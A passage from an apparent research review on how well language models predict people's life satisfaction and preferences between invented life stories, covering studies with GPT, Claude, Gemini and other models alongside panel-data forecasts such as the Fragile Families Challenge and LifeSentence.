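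GPT's and Gemma's predictions instead changed smoothly along the whole series. LLaMA's changed more weakly and unevenly. Claude's moved in the expected direction, but so little that they did not differ significantly from predictions made without the papers. When the researchers swapped the findings, making dinosaurs good for people and unicorns bad, the slope reversed. Fake papers on unrelated invented subjects produced no slope, so the effect did not come merely from reading something that looked like research.

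The published article gives the number of prompts per model as 2,800 in one place and 8,400 in another, and the preprint has a similar inconsistency. The discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the results, but it makes their precision harder to judge.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that models extrapolate from associations in language rather than reasoning abstractly. The experiment does show that three of the models extend a finding to things with similar descriptions, but it is less clear that they were wrong to do so. A person who trusted the papers and had to guess about a pet dragon might also reason that a dragon is much like a dinosaur. With no other evidence, assuming a similar effect seems better than assuming none.

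Similarity becomes a problem when two things sound alike but have different effects. For example, a prestigious job and a satisfying job appear in similar sentences, but someone could have one without the other. The experiment could not test such cases because dragons have no real effects on satisfaction. A better test would use real circumstances that have similar descriptions but are known to have different links to satisfaction. Without such a test, the experiment supports the researchers' explanation for the overrated effect of education but does not establish it.

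### Correcting a model with one sentence

If the models' errors come partly from missing knowledge about poorer countries, supplying that knowledge should reduce them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with Claude, which they chose because it had extended the fake findings least. At first, Claude predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would be about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more so. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt stating that countries in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions.

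With this sentence, Claude's predictions for all four countries fell below those for the United States. Its errors for those four countries shrank substantially, but the predictions were still too high. The sentence also changed predictions for Latin America and other places it did not mention, and it seems to have altered how much weight Claude gave to individual characteristics such as income and health.

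The improvement is useful but easy to overrate, because the sentence contained part of the answer. Somebody had to survey people in these countries before anyone could write it. A user asking a chatbot for advice could likewise add a well-established finding to the prompt, but would first have to know which of the model's assumptions needed correcting. A correction that helps with one question may also make the answer to another worse.

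### Variation among people with similar incomes

Powdthavee's study used much newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Plus. It examined how widely satisfaction varies within income groups rather than the size of each prediction's error, so it does not show whether newer models make smaller errors.

The survey asks people to place their household on a ten-step scale, from the lowest income group in their country to the highest. Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation of life satisfaction on each step, then averaged the ten results, weighting each by the number of people on that step. The average was 2.17 for people's real answers. For the models' predictions it ranged from 0.86 to 1.64, which is between 24% and 60% lower.

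In the preprint, the four older models' predictions have standard deviations of 1.07 to 1.36 across all respondents, compared with 2.28 for people's own answers, so the models compress the spread by 41% to 53%. Compression in five of the six newer models is in that range or above it. This comparison shows no sign of a general improvement, but it doesn't prove that models have failed to improve, because the two studies measured spread differently and used different settings.

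Some compression is what a good predictor should produce. Suppose that people with a certain profile give answers ranging from 4 to 10, with an average of 7. The guess with the smallest squared error is 7 for all of them, and the variation among them vanishes from the predictions. If a predictor always gives the average answer for each profile, the following holds:

spread of predictions = spread of answers × √R²

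If a predictor of this kind explained a quarter of the variation in people's answers, its predictions would have half the spread of those answers, even though no predictor could do better with the same profiles. Powdthavee's prompt encouraged such predictions by asking for the answer each person would "most likely" give. The regressions he fitted to the same data also produced predictions that varied less than people's answers.

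This also means that the model with the most realistic spread is not necessarily the most accurate. Gemini's spread was 76% of the human one. If that spread came from accurate best guesses, Gemini would have had to explain about 57% of the variation within income groups. That is close to the limit set by noise in the answers, and implausible given how little regressions usually explain. More likely, some of Gemini's variation was random, or Gemini exaggerated real differences between people. Powdthavee could not separate random variation from exaggeration because he collected only one prediction per profile. He also warns against comparing the models' compression too closely, because their settings differed.

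Compression that leaves out only unforeseeable variation doesn't worsen a best guess about one person, but it is a serious problem for estimating the chance that a choice will turn out badly. If people in a given situation average 7 but one in ten of them answers 3 or less, predicting 7 for all of them hides the risk of low satisfaction. Powdthavee found that the models roughly identified the income groups in which very low satisfaction is most common, but often misjudged how common it is.

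### The pattern that survives compression

People's answers vary most at the bottom of the income scale. Powdthavee wanted to know whether the models reproduced this pattern despite the compression. Raw standard deviations can't settle it, because a model that halves all variation also halves the difference between rich and poor. He therefore divided the standard deviation of each income group by the same model's average across the groups:

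Dⱼ = SDⱼ / Σ wₖSDₖ

Here SDⱼ is the standard deviation in income group j, and wₖ is the share of respondents in group k. A value of 1.2 means satisfaction in that group varies 20% more than the model's own average.

If people's answers have standard deviations of 3 in a poorer group and 2 in a richer group of equal size, the average is 2.5, and dividing by it gives normalised values of 1.2 and 0.8. A model with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1 would have the same normalised values, because it halves the variation in both groups. A second model with a standard deviation of 1.25 in both groups would have the same average as the first, but its normalised values would both be 1, so it would not reproduce the difference between the groups.

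The table gives the average spread and two slopes. The satisfaction slope is the rise in average satisfaction with each step up the income scale. The variation slope is the change in normalised spread with each step. It is negative if satisfaction varies less among richer people.

| Source | Average spread | Satisfaction slope | Variation slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | 0.217 | −0.049 |
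| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.256 | −0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 0.262 | −0.046 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 0.240 | −0.063 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.249 | −0.048 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 0.239 | −0.075 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 0.284 | −0.079 |

All six models predicted more variation in life satisfaction among the poor. The slope of variation against income was statistically indistinguishable from the human slope for Claude and DeepSeek, but too steep for the other four models. A group-by-group test still detected differences from the human data for every model. In the top income group, for example, the variation in people's answers was about average, while the variation in Claude's predictions was 22% above its overall average.

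The models also correctly predicted that life satisfaction varies more among unemployed people than among those in work, and more among people who feel little control over their lives than among those who feel more. The result held within countries, but the models were only moderately good at identifying the countries where the pattern is strongest.

Powdthavee then tested whether the models produced this pattern because the profiles stated people's incomes. He took 2,000 respondents, 200 from each income group, and removed income from their profiles. Claude's variation slope hardly changed, from −0.055 to −0.054. The pattern also remained for Gemini and DeepSeek, though somewhat weaker.

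In a second test, he changed only the income in each profile, assigning the person each of the ten income positions in turn. Claude's average prediction rose by 0.154 points per step, so its predictions clearly depended on income. But the variation in its predictions did not decline overall from the poorest position to the richest, and was slightly higher at both ends.

The pattern therefore comes mostly from the rest of the profile, which includes education, work, hardship and perceived control. Claude can predict each person's satisfaction from these circumstances, and the predictions then vary more among poor people, even if it has not learned that satisfaction varies more among them. Powdthavee's regressions reproduced much of the pattern in the same way, although nothing in them represented differences in variation. The result is good evidence that models combine many circumstances in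 a broadly sensible way, but a model could produce it without any special insight into the lives of poor people.

### Why the income gradient looked too flat and then too steep

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that models underestimated how much satisfaction rises with income. In Powdthavee's later study, none of the six models did so. They predicted a rise of 0.239 to 0.284 points per income step, slightly more than the 0.217 points among people, though for Gemini and Gemma the excess is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

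One possible reason is that the models changed. The older ones dated from 2024 and early 2025, and their successors may have learned more accurate links. But the two studies also calculated different things. Pataranutaporn and colleagues estimated the coefficient for income while holding health, education, work and other characteristics constant. Powdthavee's satisfaction slopes simply compare people on different income steps, who also tend to differ in all those other ways. The two quantities are related as follows:

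simple slope = income coefficient + Σ (coefficient of each other characteristic × its average change per income step)

A model can underestimate income's own contribution to life satisfaction and still predict too large a gap between rich and poor. Suppose that, among real people, each income step goes with 0.15 points more satisfaction when everything else is equal, and that the better health and more secure work of people one step up add another 0.07. The simple slope, which combines the two, is 0.22. If a model instead gives income 0.10 and the other advantages 0.15, its simple slope is 0.25.

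The older models overrated health, unemployment and education, so this explanation fits their other errors. Powdthavee did not report income coefficients with those controls for the newer models, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from better models and how much from the method.

This matters for advice because someone considering a pay rise expects their income to change while most other things stay the same. A simple slope describes how much more satisfied richer people are, including any difference due to their other advantages. A model could reproduce that slope perfectly and still misjudge how much the extra money alone would add to someone's satisfaction.

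### From predicting answers to judging lives

The regression was fitted to about 51,000 people's answers from the same survey, while the language models had only their general training, which may have included published findings from the survey but did not fit them to its answers. The comparison is still fair for someone choosing a tool to estimate life satisfaction, and the regression is the better tool. The constant guess is a more informative baseline for testing what a model can learn from human text, and the older models did modestly better than it.

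A comparison with human predictions would have been even more useful, but neither study asked people to predict satisfaction from the same profiles. We therefore don't know whether the models did better or worse than a thoughtful person would. An average error of 1.57 points might be large compared with a regression's but still smaller than most people's.

The profiles also made the model's task easier than it would be when someone asks for advice. Several entries were people's own ratings of their lives rather than plain facts about their circumstances, including ratings of their health, their social class and how free they felt. Even income was self-rated on a scale. A cheerful person may rate all of these and life satisfaction highly, so a model can do well by inferring life satisfaction from the other ratings. Someone deciding whether to move to a new city can describe the salary and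 the flat, but can't yet report how free they will feel there.

Self-ratings also complicate the finding that models underrate freedom. In the survey's numbering, the question about freedom comes directly before the one about life satisfaction, and both use a scale from 1 to 10. Mood or a habit of choosing high numbers may explain some of the strong link between the answers. If so, the smaller weight that models give freedom might be closer to how much it matters to well-being, even though that weight predicts the answers less well. The data can't show whether this is the case, so a model that departs from the survey isn't necessarily wrong about people's lives.

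A coefficient also does not measure the benefit of having more of something, because the survey data are cross-sectional. For example, dissatisfied people may be more likely to lose their jobs.

Education shows that a coefficient can be misleading when treated as advice. If education helps people get better jobs and stay healthy, a regression that holds work and health constant excludes the main ways it could improve their lives. The researchers applied the same controls to the models' predictions, so the models did get the coefficient wrong. That error doesn't mean a chatbot would be wrong to encourage someone to finish a degree, because that person would also gain any benefits that come through a better job.

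Powdthavee's test with assigned incomes comes closest to the question facing someone choosing between two salaries, because it changes the income and keeps the person the same. Claude's predictions of life satisfaction rose by about 1.4 points from the lowest income position to the highest. No one in the survey went through such a change, so there is no human figure to compare this with. The test also left unchanged whatever the profile reported about going without food, medicine or cash. Some profiles must therefore have described households in the top income group that could not afford medicine, even though relief from such hardship is one of the main benefits of having more money.

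The profiles also leave out much of what people consider when they choose. They record how important friends are to someone, but not whether any live nearby, and they contain nothing about commuting or sleep. Neither study tests what the models would predict about what the employee would give up in choosing between the two offices, or what the students would give up in choosing between pay and rest.

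## Choosing between whole lives

Satisfaction surveys don't show how much income people would give up for a longer life or easier work. Researchers can study these trade-offs by asking people to choose between lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of invented life stories to Americans and to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. It was a less reliable guide to how much income people would trade for other things, and the study could not test whether the preferred lives were better to live.

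### Twenty-eight invented lives

Economists usually estimate the value of a longer life from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Luttmer explains in *Living Large or Long?* (2024) that this method relies on people judging very small risks of death correctly. Someone choosing between two completed lives doesn't have to judge any probabilities, because each life story states how long the person lived.

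Before language models were in wide use, a research assistant wrote 28 template stories, half about women and half about men. Each story covers a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death in three to five paragraphs. One sample story, which the researchers kept out of the experiment, is about Mia, a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

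The researchers varied five details at random:

- age at death, from 60 to 90
- yearly household income, from two thirds to four thirds of a typical figure for the person's job
- year of death, from 2000 to 2019, which together with age at death determined the year of birth
- whether the story mentioned hardship at work, such as Mia's arguments with her brothers about the band
- whether it mentioned good health before any final illness

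Because these details varied within the same story, the researchers could separate the details' effects from those of everything else about that life. If people choose a life more often when it ends at 85 than at 65, the extra years are the reason, since the job, marriage and hobbies stay the same.

The human respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first wave, in spring 2025, included 3,050 people who passed the quality checks. Each read six pairs of stories and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" for each pair, typically spending about two minutes on each. In a second wave, 2,162 of them judged six pairs, one of which they had seen about four weeks earlier. After weighting the sample to resemble the US adult population, the researchers had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

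They also had to make sure that respondents weren't getting a chatbot to answer for them, which would have meant comparing one model with another. For one check, they told people early in the survey how to answer a question that appeared much later. OpenAI's Operator, a program that can fill in web forms, failed this check in all four trials.

GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs one at a time, after being told it was an adult American. In what the study calls direct choice, it had to complete "I prefer the life of the person in Option" with A or B. In reasoned choice, it could work through the options first. In one example, the alternative to Mia's life was a married life with a joint income of $124,000, a failed adoption and death from cancer at 79. The paper includes four summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning about this pair, and all four favour the married life.

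Chandra and colleagues (2025) made the design public in March 2025, when they registered the human survey as *Living Large or Long*. But the researchers collected GPT-5.4's choices before publishing any results, so contamination is unlikely to explain the model's success.

### Predicting a stranger's choice

Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61% of the time and different ones 39% of the time. Because each story was about equally likely to be chosen, the correlation between their choices is the difference between these shares, 0.22. The correlation between a person's choice and GPT-5.4's was 0.33 for direct choice and 0.36 for reasoned choice. The table converts these correlations into rates of agreement.

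| Basis for predicting a person's choice | Share of choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, direct choice | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned choice | 68% |
| The story most people prefer (estimate) | 71% |
| The same person's choice about four weeks earlier | 74% |

One person's answer is a poor guide to another's, because people often choose inconsistently and some have unusual tastes. A model can do better just by consistently picking the story that most people prefer. A predictor that knew the majority preference but nothing about the individual could reach an estimated 71% at best. GPT-5.4 comes within three to five points of that, which is impressive for a model that had seen none of the human answers.

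Abdel Haq and colleagues don't compare GPT-5.4 with a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer life, so its skill is hard to judge. They fitted a regression to people's choices, using the five varied details, the order of the stories and a separate value for each template. It explained 20% of the variation. The correlation of 0.22 between two people implies that the stories can explain only about 22%, so the regression captured nearly all of what they could explain. GPT-5.4 explained 11% to 13%, calculated by squaring its correlations. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.4, which had to pick one story while the regression could predict a probability. Even so, as with life satisfaction in the World Values Survey, a simple formula fitted to human answers seems to predict them better than a language model does.

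### Noise, disagreement and accuracy

People's choices can differ from GPT-5.4's because people answer carelessly, because they disagree with one another, or because GPT-5.4 is wrong about what most of them prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much each contributes.

They began with noise. When people saw the same pair again, their two choices had a correlation of 0.49. Suppose that people follow their real preference most of the time and otherwise choose at random. The correlation between their two answers is then the square of the share of answers that follow the preference:

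(1 − random share)² = 0.489

The random share is therefore about 30%. For GPT-5.4, whose correlation with its own repeated choices was 0.83 to 0.88, the share is 6% to 9%. The calculation counts every changed answer as noise, although some respondents may have changed their minds over the four weeks.

The researchers then estimated how much people's preferences differ. If everyone had the same preferences, two people's answers would correlate as strongly as one person's repeated answers, at 0.49. The correlation between people was 0.22. Using an assumption about how opinion varies across pairs of stories, the researchers estimated that on average 80% of people really prefer one story in a pair and 20% prefer the other. Noise in the answers brings the observed split closer to even, at 71% to 29%.

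What remains is GPT-5.4's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs for which it correctly works out what the majority prefers:

accuracy = correlation between person and model / (human consistency × model consistency × consensus)

Each consistency is one minus the random share. Consensus is the average gap between majority and minority, which is 0.592 before rounding. For direct choice, the calculation is:

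0.326 / (0.699 × 0.912 × 0.592) ≈ 0.86

The same calculation for reasoned choice gives 0.92. These figures differ slightly from rates of agreement with the majority because the calculation assumes that GPT-5.4 guesses when it fails to work out the majority preference, and that half of its guesses are right. Its underlying preference would therefore match the majority's in about 93% of pairs for direct choice and 96% for reasoned choice.

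The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points. The 95% ranges start at roughly 63% (direct) and 67% (reasoned) and extend past 100%, the maximum possible accuracy. The data are therefore consistent with perfect accuracy and with missing the majority preference in a third of pairs. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how much people agree, because the experiment used 21,270 different versions of the pairs and two people rarely saw the same one.

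The estimate also assumes that GPT-5.4 is equally likely to make a mistake on any pair. If its mistakes are mostly on pairs where people are nearly evenly split, each one hardly lowers the correlation, so it could be making more mistakes than estimated. Those mistakes would matter less, because almost as many people prefer the life it chose as prefer the other.

### How much income a longer life is worth

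A model could often side with the majority just by recognising that one life sounds happier. Abdel Haq and colleagues ran the same regression on people's choices and GPT-5.4's to find out how much income each would exchange for other things. The regression measures how strongly each detail affects the choice. It uses the logarithms of income and length of life, so their effects depend on the percentage difference between the two lives.

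The upper rows of the table show how strongly GPT-5.4 responded to each detail, with people's response set to 1. The lower rows show each detail's value in terms of income, calculated by dividing the response to that detail by the response to income.

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct choice | GPT-5.4, reasoned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to length of life | 1.00 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
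| Response to hardship at work | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of a longer life | 1.00 | 1.84 / 1.27 = 1.45 | 2.02 / 0.89 = 2.27 |
| Value placed on hardship | 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.27 = 0.69 | 1.56 / 0.89 = 1.75 |

Dividing by the response to income also removes the effect of careless answers. If a fifth of people chose at random, the average responses to income and to length of life would both shrink by a fifth, and their ratio would stay the same.

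When GPT-5.4 chose directly, it therefore valued a longer life about 45% more highly than people did, and when it reasoned first, about 127% more highly. (The paper reports 44% and 126%, calculated before rounding.) Suppose people would give up $4,000 a year in income for a small increase in their length of life. GPT-5.4's direct choices would imply giving up about $5,800 a year for the same increase, and its choices after reasoning about $9,100. Someone who asked GPT-5.4 whether to leave a well-paid but unhealthy job might get advice that puts more weight on living longer than most people would.

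Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that the direct-choice values are within 50% of the human ones and that the differences are not statistically significant. But the standard error on the 44% gap is 24 percentage points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 90%. GPT-5.4 and people may value longer lives equally, but the study doesn't show this. For reasoned choice, the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

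Reasoning made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at valuing a longer life. Li and Ji similarly found that models that described people's answers well in their climate experiments could still misjudge the effects of the interventions. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning directs attention to the most striking features of a story, while judging trade-offs between income and years of life depends more on intuition.

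GPT-5.4 was good at judging which lives people find attractive overall, though less accurate about how much income extra years are worth to them. The regression estimates how much income each of the 28 story templates is worth, as a package of work, relationships, hobbies and manner of death, compared with the average story. A value of 0.5, for example, means that the package is worth as much as a 65% rise in income. GPT-5.4's values explained 84% of the variation in people's values for direct choice and 58% for reasoned choice. They were also on about the right scale. When people's values for two stories differed by one point, GPT-5.4's differed on average by 1.00 points for direct choice and 1.28 for reasoned choice.

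The researchers repeated the study with six older or smaller OpenAI models.

| Model | Correlation with a person's choice | Value of a longer life, compared with people's | Value placed on hardship, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct choice | 0.33 | +44% | −32% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoned choice | 0.36 | +126% | +75% |
| o3 | 0.36 | +42% | +76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.33 | −31% | −31% |
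| o4 mini | 0.30 | +21% | +65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | −5% | +20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.27 | −51% | −45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 | −72% | +34% |

GPT-4o came closest to the value people placed on a longer life, although it was worse than GPT-5.4 at predicting choices and much less consistent. GPT-4o mini valued a longer life at less than a third of what people did, while GPT-5.4's reasoned choices implied a value more than twice as high as people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that at least one model reproduces human preferences quantitatively. This is a modest claim, because someone asking for advice could not tell which model that was without human data to check against. All the models also came from one company and faced one set of stories, so the results may not carry over to other models or to differently written lives.

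### Story order and personal details

GPT-5.4's choices also depended on which story came first, which should not matter. Order affected people's choices too. When GPT-5.4 chose directly, the effect was about five times as large as in people and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned before choosing, the effect was 1.7 times as large as in people and in the same direction. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in decisions about allocating resources. Each model in that study had a systematic attitude to risk, but its preferences changed with how the options were presented.

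The researchers had tried to avoid this by testing different labels for the two stories. In early tests with GPT-4o, there was little overall bias towards either position with A and B, more with 1 and 2, and most with X and Y. They chose A and B, but GPT-5.4's direct choices still depended heavily on the order of the stories. Because the order was random and the regression allowed for it, this should not distort the valuations much. But someone asking for advice usually describes the options once, in one order. The tests with GPT-4o suggest that order matters most when the decision is close. Swapping the stories changed the probability the model gave to a story by about 11 percentage points on average when it was at least 80% certain, and by about 28 points when it was less than 60% certain. Asking again with the options reversed is an easy way to check whether the order affected the answer.

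People asking for advice can also describe themselves. This should help, because the decomposition implies that one person in five prefers the less popular life. In principle, a predictor given each person's real preference could be right 85% of the time, compared with 71% for one given only the majority's preference. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the respondent's answers to eight questions, including how willing they were to take risks and how important a long life was to them.

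| Information about the respondent | Correlation with their choices, direct | Correlation with their choices, reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Demographic details | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Demographic details and attitudes | 0.36 | 0.33 |

GPT-5.4 used the information, because its choices changed more than when it answered the same question again. But the changes didn't bring it much closer to the right person's choices. They also made its answers less consistent, and its valuations of the 28 stories became less accurate in every version. The value it placed on a longer life moved closer to the human value in some versions and further from it in another.

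Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned how preferences vary with personal characteristics, because many of the texts they learned from reveal little about the writer. The eight attitudes may also be a poor guide to which story a person will choose, in which case nobody could have used them to predict choices well. Park and colleagues had more success with two-hour interviews, which helped predict survey answers but not choices in economic games. A user who adds a few facts about themselves may therefore get advice that sounds more personal but doesn't match what they want any better.

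### Preferred lives and happier lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that what people write may sometimes reveal their preferences better than what they do. Someone who believes life is priceless may still forget to wear a seatbelt, and temptation or a focus on the present can also distort larger decisions. People have more time to reflect when they write. Novels let readers follow a marriage or an ambition to its end, Reddit users discuss their career regrets, and obituary writers pick out what mattered in a life. A model trained on all of this might have learned what people value when they think carefully, even if they don't always act on it.

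This is a reasonable argument for studying models, but the experiment doesn't test it. The experiment judged answers against choices people made in an online survey. Where GPT-5.4 differed from those choices, such as on the value of a longer life, it may have been wrong about people, or it may have picked up a considered view that respondents missed in their two minutes with each pair. The researchers acknowledge that models could be reproducing people's biases rather than their real preferences. They propose testing models on problems where people are known to make mistakes and the best decision is known.

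The stories also limit what the choices can show about well-being, because no one had lived the lives they describe. There was no satisfaction to measure and no way to find out whether readers had chosen well. A folk musician with Mia's life might have loved it, even if most readers would turn it down.

One advantage of choices over ratings is that they can reflect the value of living longer. Two people might rate their satisfaction at 8 every year until they die, one at age 60 and the other at 90. Their average ratings would be the same, but most people would presumably prefer the longer life.

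But people may prefer a life without expecting it to be happier. In the survey study by Benjamin and colleagues, choices matched expected happiness least often in the scenarios that students regarded as typical of their important decisions. Expected happiness explained 56% of the variation in choices between an apple and an orange, but only 24% in choices between following a passion and pursuing a more practical career. Among students who expected one of these paths to make them happier than the other, 35% expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, and only 3% said the reverse. The choices in the life-story study are more like career decisions than choices of fruit, so readers may well have preferred some lives for reasons other than happiness.

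When asked about such mismatches in general, only 7% of the students said any of theirs were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. *What Do People Want?*, which estimated people's priorities from their stated choices, also suggests that theories of well-being overemphasize happiness and life satisfaction and underemphasize more concrete parts of life. The size of the gap depends partly on which measure of well-being people are asked about. In the Denver sample, choices conflicted with expected life satisfaction 11% of the time and with expected happiness 17% of the time.

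These conflicts affect the valuations most when money is involved. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as sleep, friends or a short commute, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. Valuing those things by people's choices therefore gives lower figures than valuing them by expected happiness. If the same is true of a longer life, GPT-5.4's higher value could be too high as an estimate of what people choose but closer to what they expect would make them happy. The scenarios didn't test this, since none involved length of life.

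Benjamin and colleagues also ran a small pilot that resembles the life stories more closely. They asked students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and which would make them happier. On each question, most chose 1990. Most of those whose two answers conflicted chose to be born in 1990 but expected to be happier if born in 1950. Year of birth also varied in the life stories, but Abdel Haq and colleagues asked only which life people preferred. If they had also asked which life would be happier, they could have tested whether GPT-5.4 can distinguish the life people prefer from the one they think would be happier.

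## Predicting lives over years from panel studies

Because panel studies follow real people for years, researchers can give a model the early part of someone's record and compare its prediction with what happened later, which they cannot do with invented life stories. How well a language model does depends partly on how predictable lives are. If the best available methods can hardly predict who will be satisfied six years later, a language model's failure to do so is weak evidence of poor judgment.

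### Hundreds of outcomes, six years ahead

The best-known attempt was the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes at age 15 from data collected up to age 9. The data came from what was then called the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000 and deliberately included many with unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at each child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that no entry was very accurate and that the best ones did only modestly better than an expert-designed regression on four variables.

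Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the same data to predict 484 outcomes, ranging from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. The team prepared more than 15,000 variables from the earlier surveys and trained up to 15,160 statistical models per outcome, none of them a language model. With so many models, the best score could be due to luck, so the team picked the best model using some families and scored it on others.

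The median R² was 0.03, barely better than predicting the average for everyone. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did not beat the average. The researchers also measured skill, defined as the model's R² minus the R² of a regression on the single earlier variable most closely related to the outcome. The median skill was 0.01, and it was only 0.06 even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35.

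The most predictable outcomes were mostly ones that change slowly. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income.

These figures show what common methods achieved with one dataset, and better methods or more data might raise them. They come from 2,121 families, half the sample, because the team is leaving the other half untouched until after peer review. But a poor choice of methods is unlikely to explain such low figures. On the five outcomes that both projects predicted, the models performed about as well as the Challenge's winning entries, which came from many teams working in different ways. The test was also easier than real forecasting in that all the children belonged to one cohort, so the models never had to apply patterns from one period to a later one.

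### Satisfaction and happiness among the outcomes

The appendix lists results for every outcome, including several close to well-being.

| Outcome when the child was 15 | Who answered | R², best model | R², single earlier variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver's satisfaction with own life | Caregiver | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Child is unhappy, sad or depressed | Caregiver | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Depression scale | Child | 0.05 | 0.01 |
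| Happiness scale | Child | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| "I love life" | Child | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| "I feel happy" | Child | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Caregivers' life satisfaction was much more predictable than the typical outcome, but an R² of 0.15 is still low. If noise limits R² to between 0.62 and 0.75, as it does for other single life-satisfaction questions, the best model reached about a fifth to a quarter of the maximum. A single earlier variable was enough to achieve most of that R², and it may well have been the answer to a similar question, since the study asked parents many of the same things in each round.

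Everything the study had recorded about the teenagers' first nine years barely predicted their own happiness. Noise in single answers can't fully explain this, because the happiness scale combines several answers, which cancels out some of the noise, and it still reached only 0.03.

The adult result is probably the better guide to what a chatbot could predict about its users, since most of them are presumably adults. Among all 484 outcomes, those about parents had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those about the children. The difference remained when Cantrell and colleagues separated outcomes that the study had measured before from those it had not. The reason may be that adults' lives are more settled, but the data can't rule out other explanations.

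The models also predicted caregivers' reports that a child was unhappy better than they predicted the child's own answer to "I feel sad", for which R² was 0.03. Caregivers may see something that teenagers don't report. Or a caregiver who described a child as difficult and anxious at nine may tend to describe the child the same way at 15, in which case the models are partly predicting how the caregiver tends to describe the child.

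### What a low R² means for two lives

An R² of 0.03 is hard to picture. Suppose instead that a judge sees the early records of two people picked at random and has to say which of them will later score higher on some outcome. If predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the chance of ranking the two people correctly is:

P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The ranking is correct when the difference between the two predictions has the same sign as the difference between the two outcomes. These differences also have a correlation of *r*. The signs match half the time when *r* is 0 and always match when *r* is 1.

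For a predictor whose forecasts are neither too bold nor too cautious, *r* is the square root of R². The median outcome in the study therefore gives:

r = √0.03 ≈ 0.173

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.174 / 3.142 ≈ 0.555

The judge would be right about 55.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values. The calculation is approximate for survey answers, which come in whole steps and often tie.

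| Basis for the ranking | *r* | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 50% |
| Median of the 484 outcomes | 0.17 | 55.5% |
| Child's score on the depression scale | 0.22 | 57% |
| Caregiver's life satisfaction, single earlier variable | 0.35 | 61% |
| Caregiver's life satisfaction, best model | 0.39 | 63% |
| Well-being as rated by someone who knows the person | 0.42 | 64% |
| Child's height | 0.79 | 79% |
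| Perfect knowledge of underlying life satisfaction | 0.79 to 0.87 | 79% to 83% |

For caregivers' life satisfaction, the best of thousands of models raised the share of correct rankings by only one or two percentage points over a single earlier variable. The 64% comes from the meta-analysis that Lucas cites, in which people rated the present well-being of someone they knew. The best model did almost as well using information at least six years old, although the two figures come from different people and questions.

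Because the answers are noisy, even someone with perfect knowledge would rank only about 80% of pairs of caregivers correctly. A language model that ranked 60% correctly would be close to the best anyone has achieved with these data, even though 60% looks poor against a target of 100%.

### Language models trained on life histories

The Fragile Families models represent each life as a row of numbers. A language model can process a life written as text and draw on what it learned in training about things like apprenticeships and diabetes. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps, using records of 65,606 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984. They wrote each person's life as a list of dated events, such as starting a full-time job as a mechanical engineer at 24, with yearly figures for income, job prestige, and satisfaction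 with health and life.

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model, Mistral Small 3.1, on the records of four fifths of the people and tested the resulting model, also called LifeSentence, on the rest. In the main test, the model received a person's record up to some point and predicted the next event and the person's age when it happened.

| Model | Event correct | Event and age correct | Average error in age when the event was correct |
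|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 1.15 years |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 58.2% | 15.0% | 1.78 years |
| GRU (neural network) | 56.5% | 13.8% | 2.23 years |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 2.22 years |

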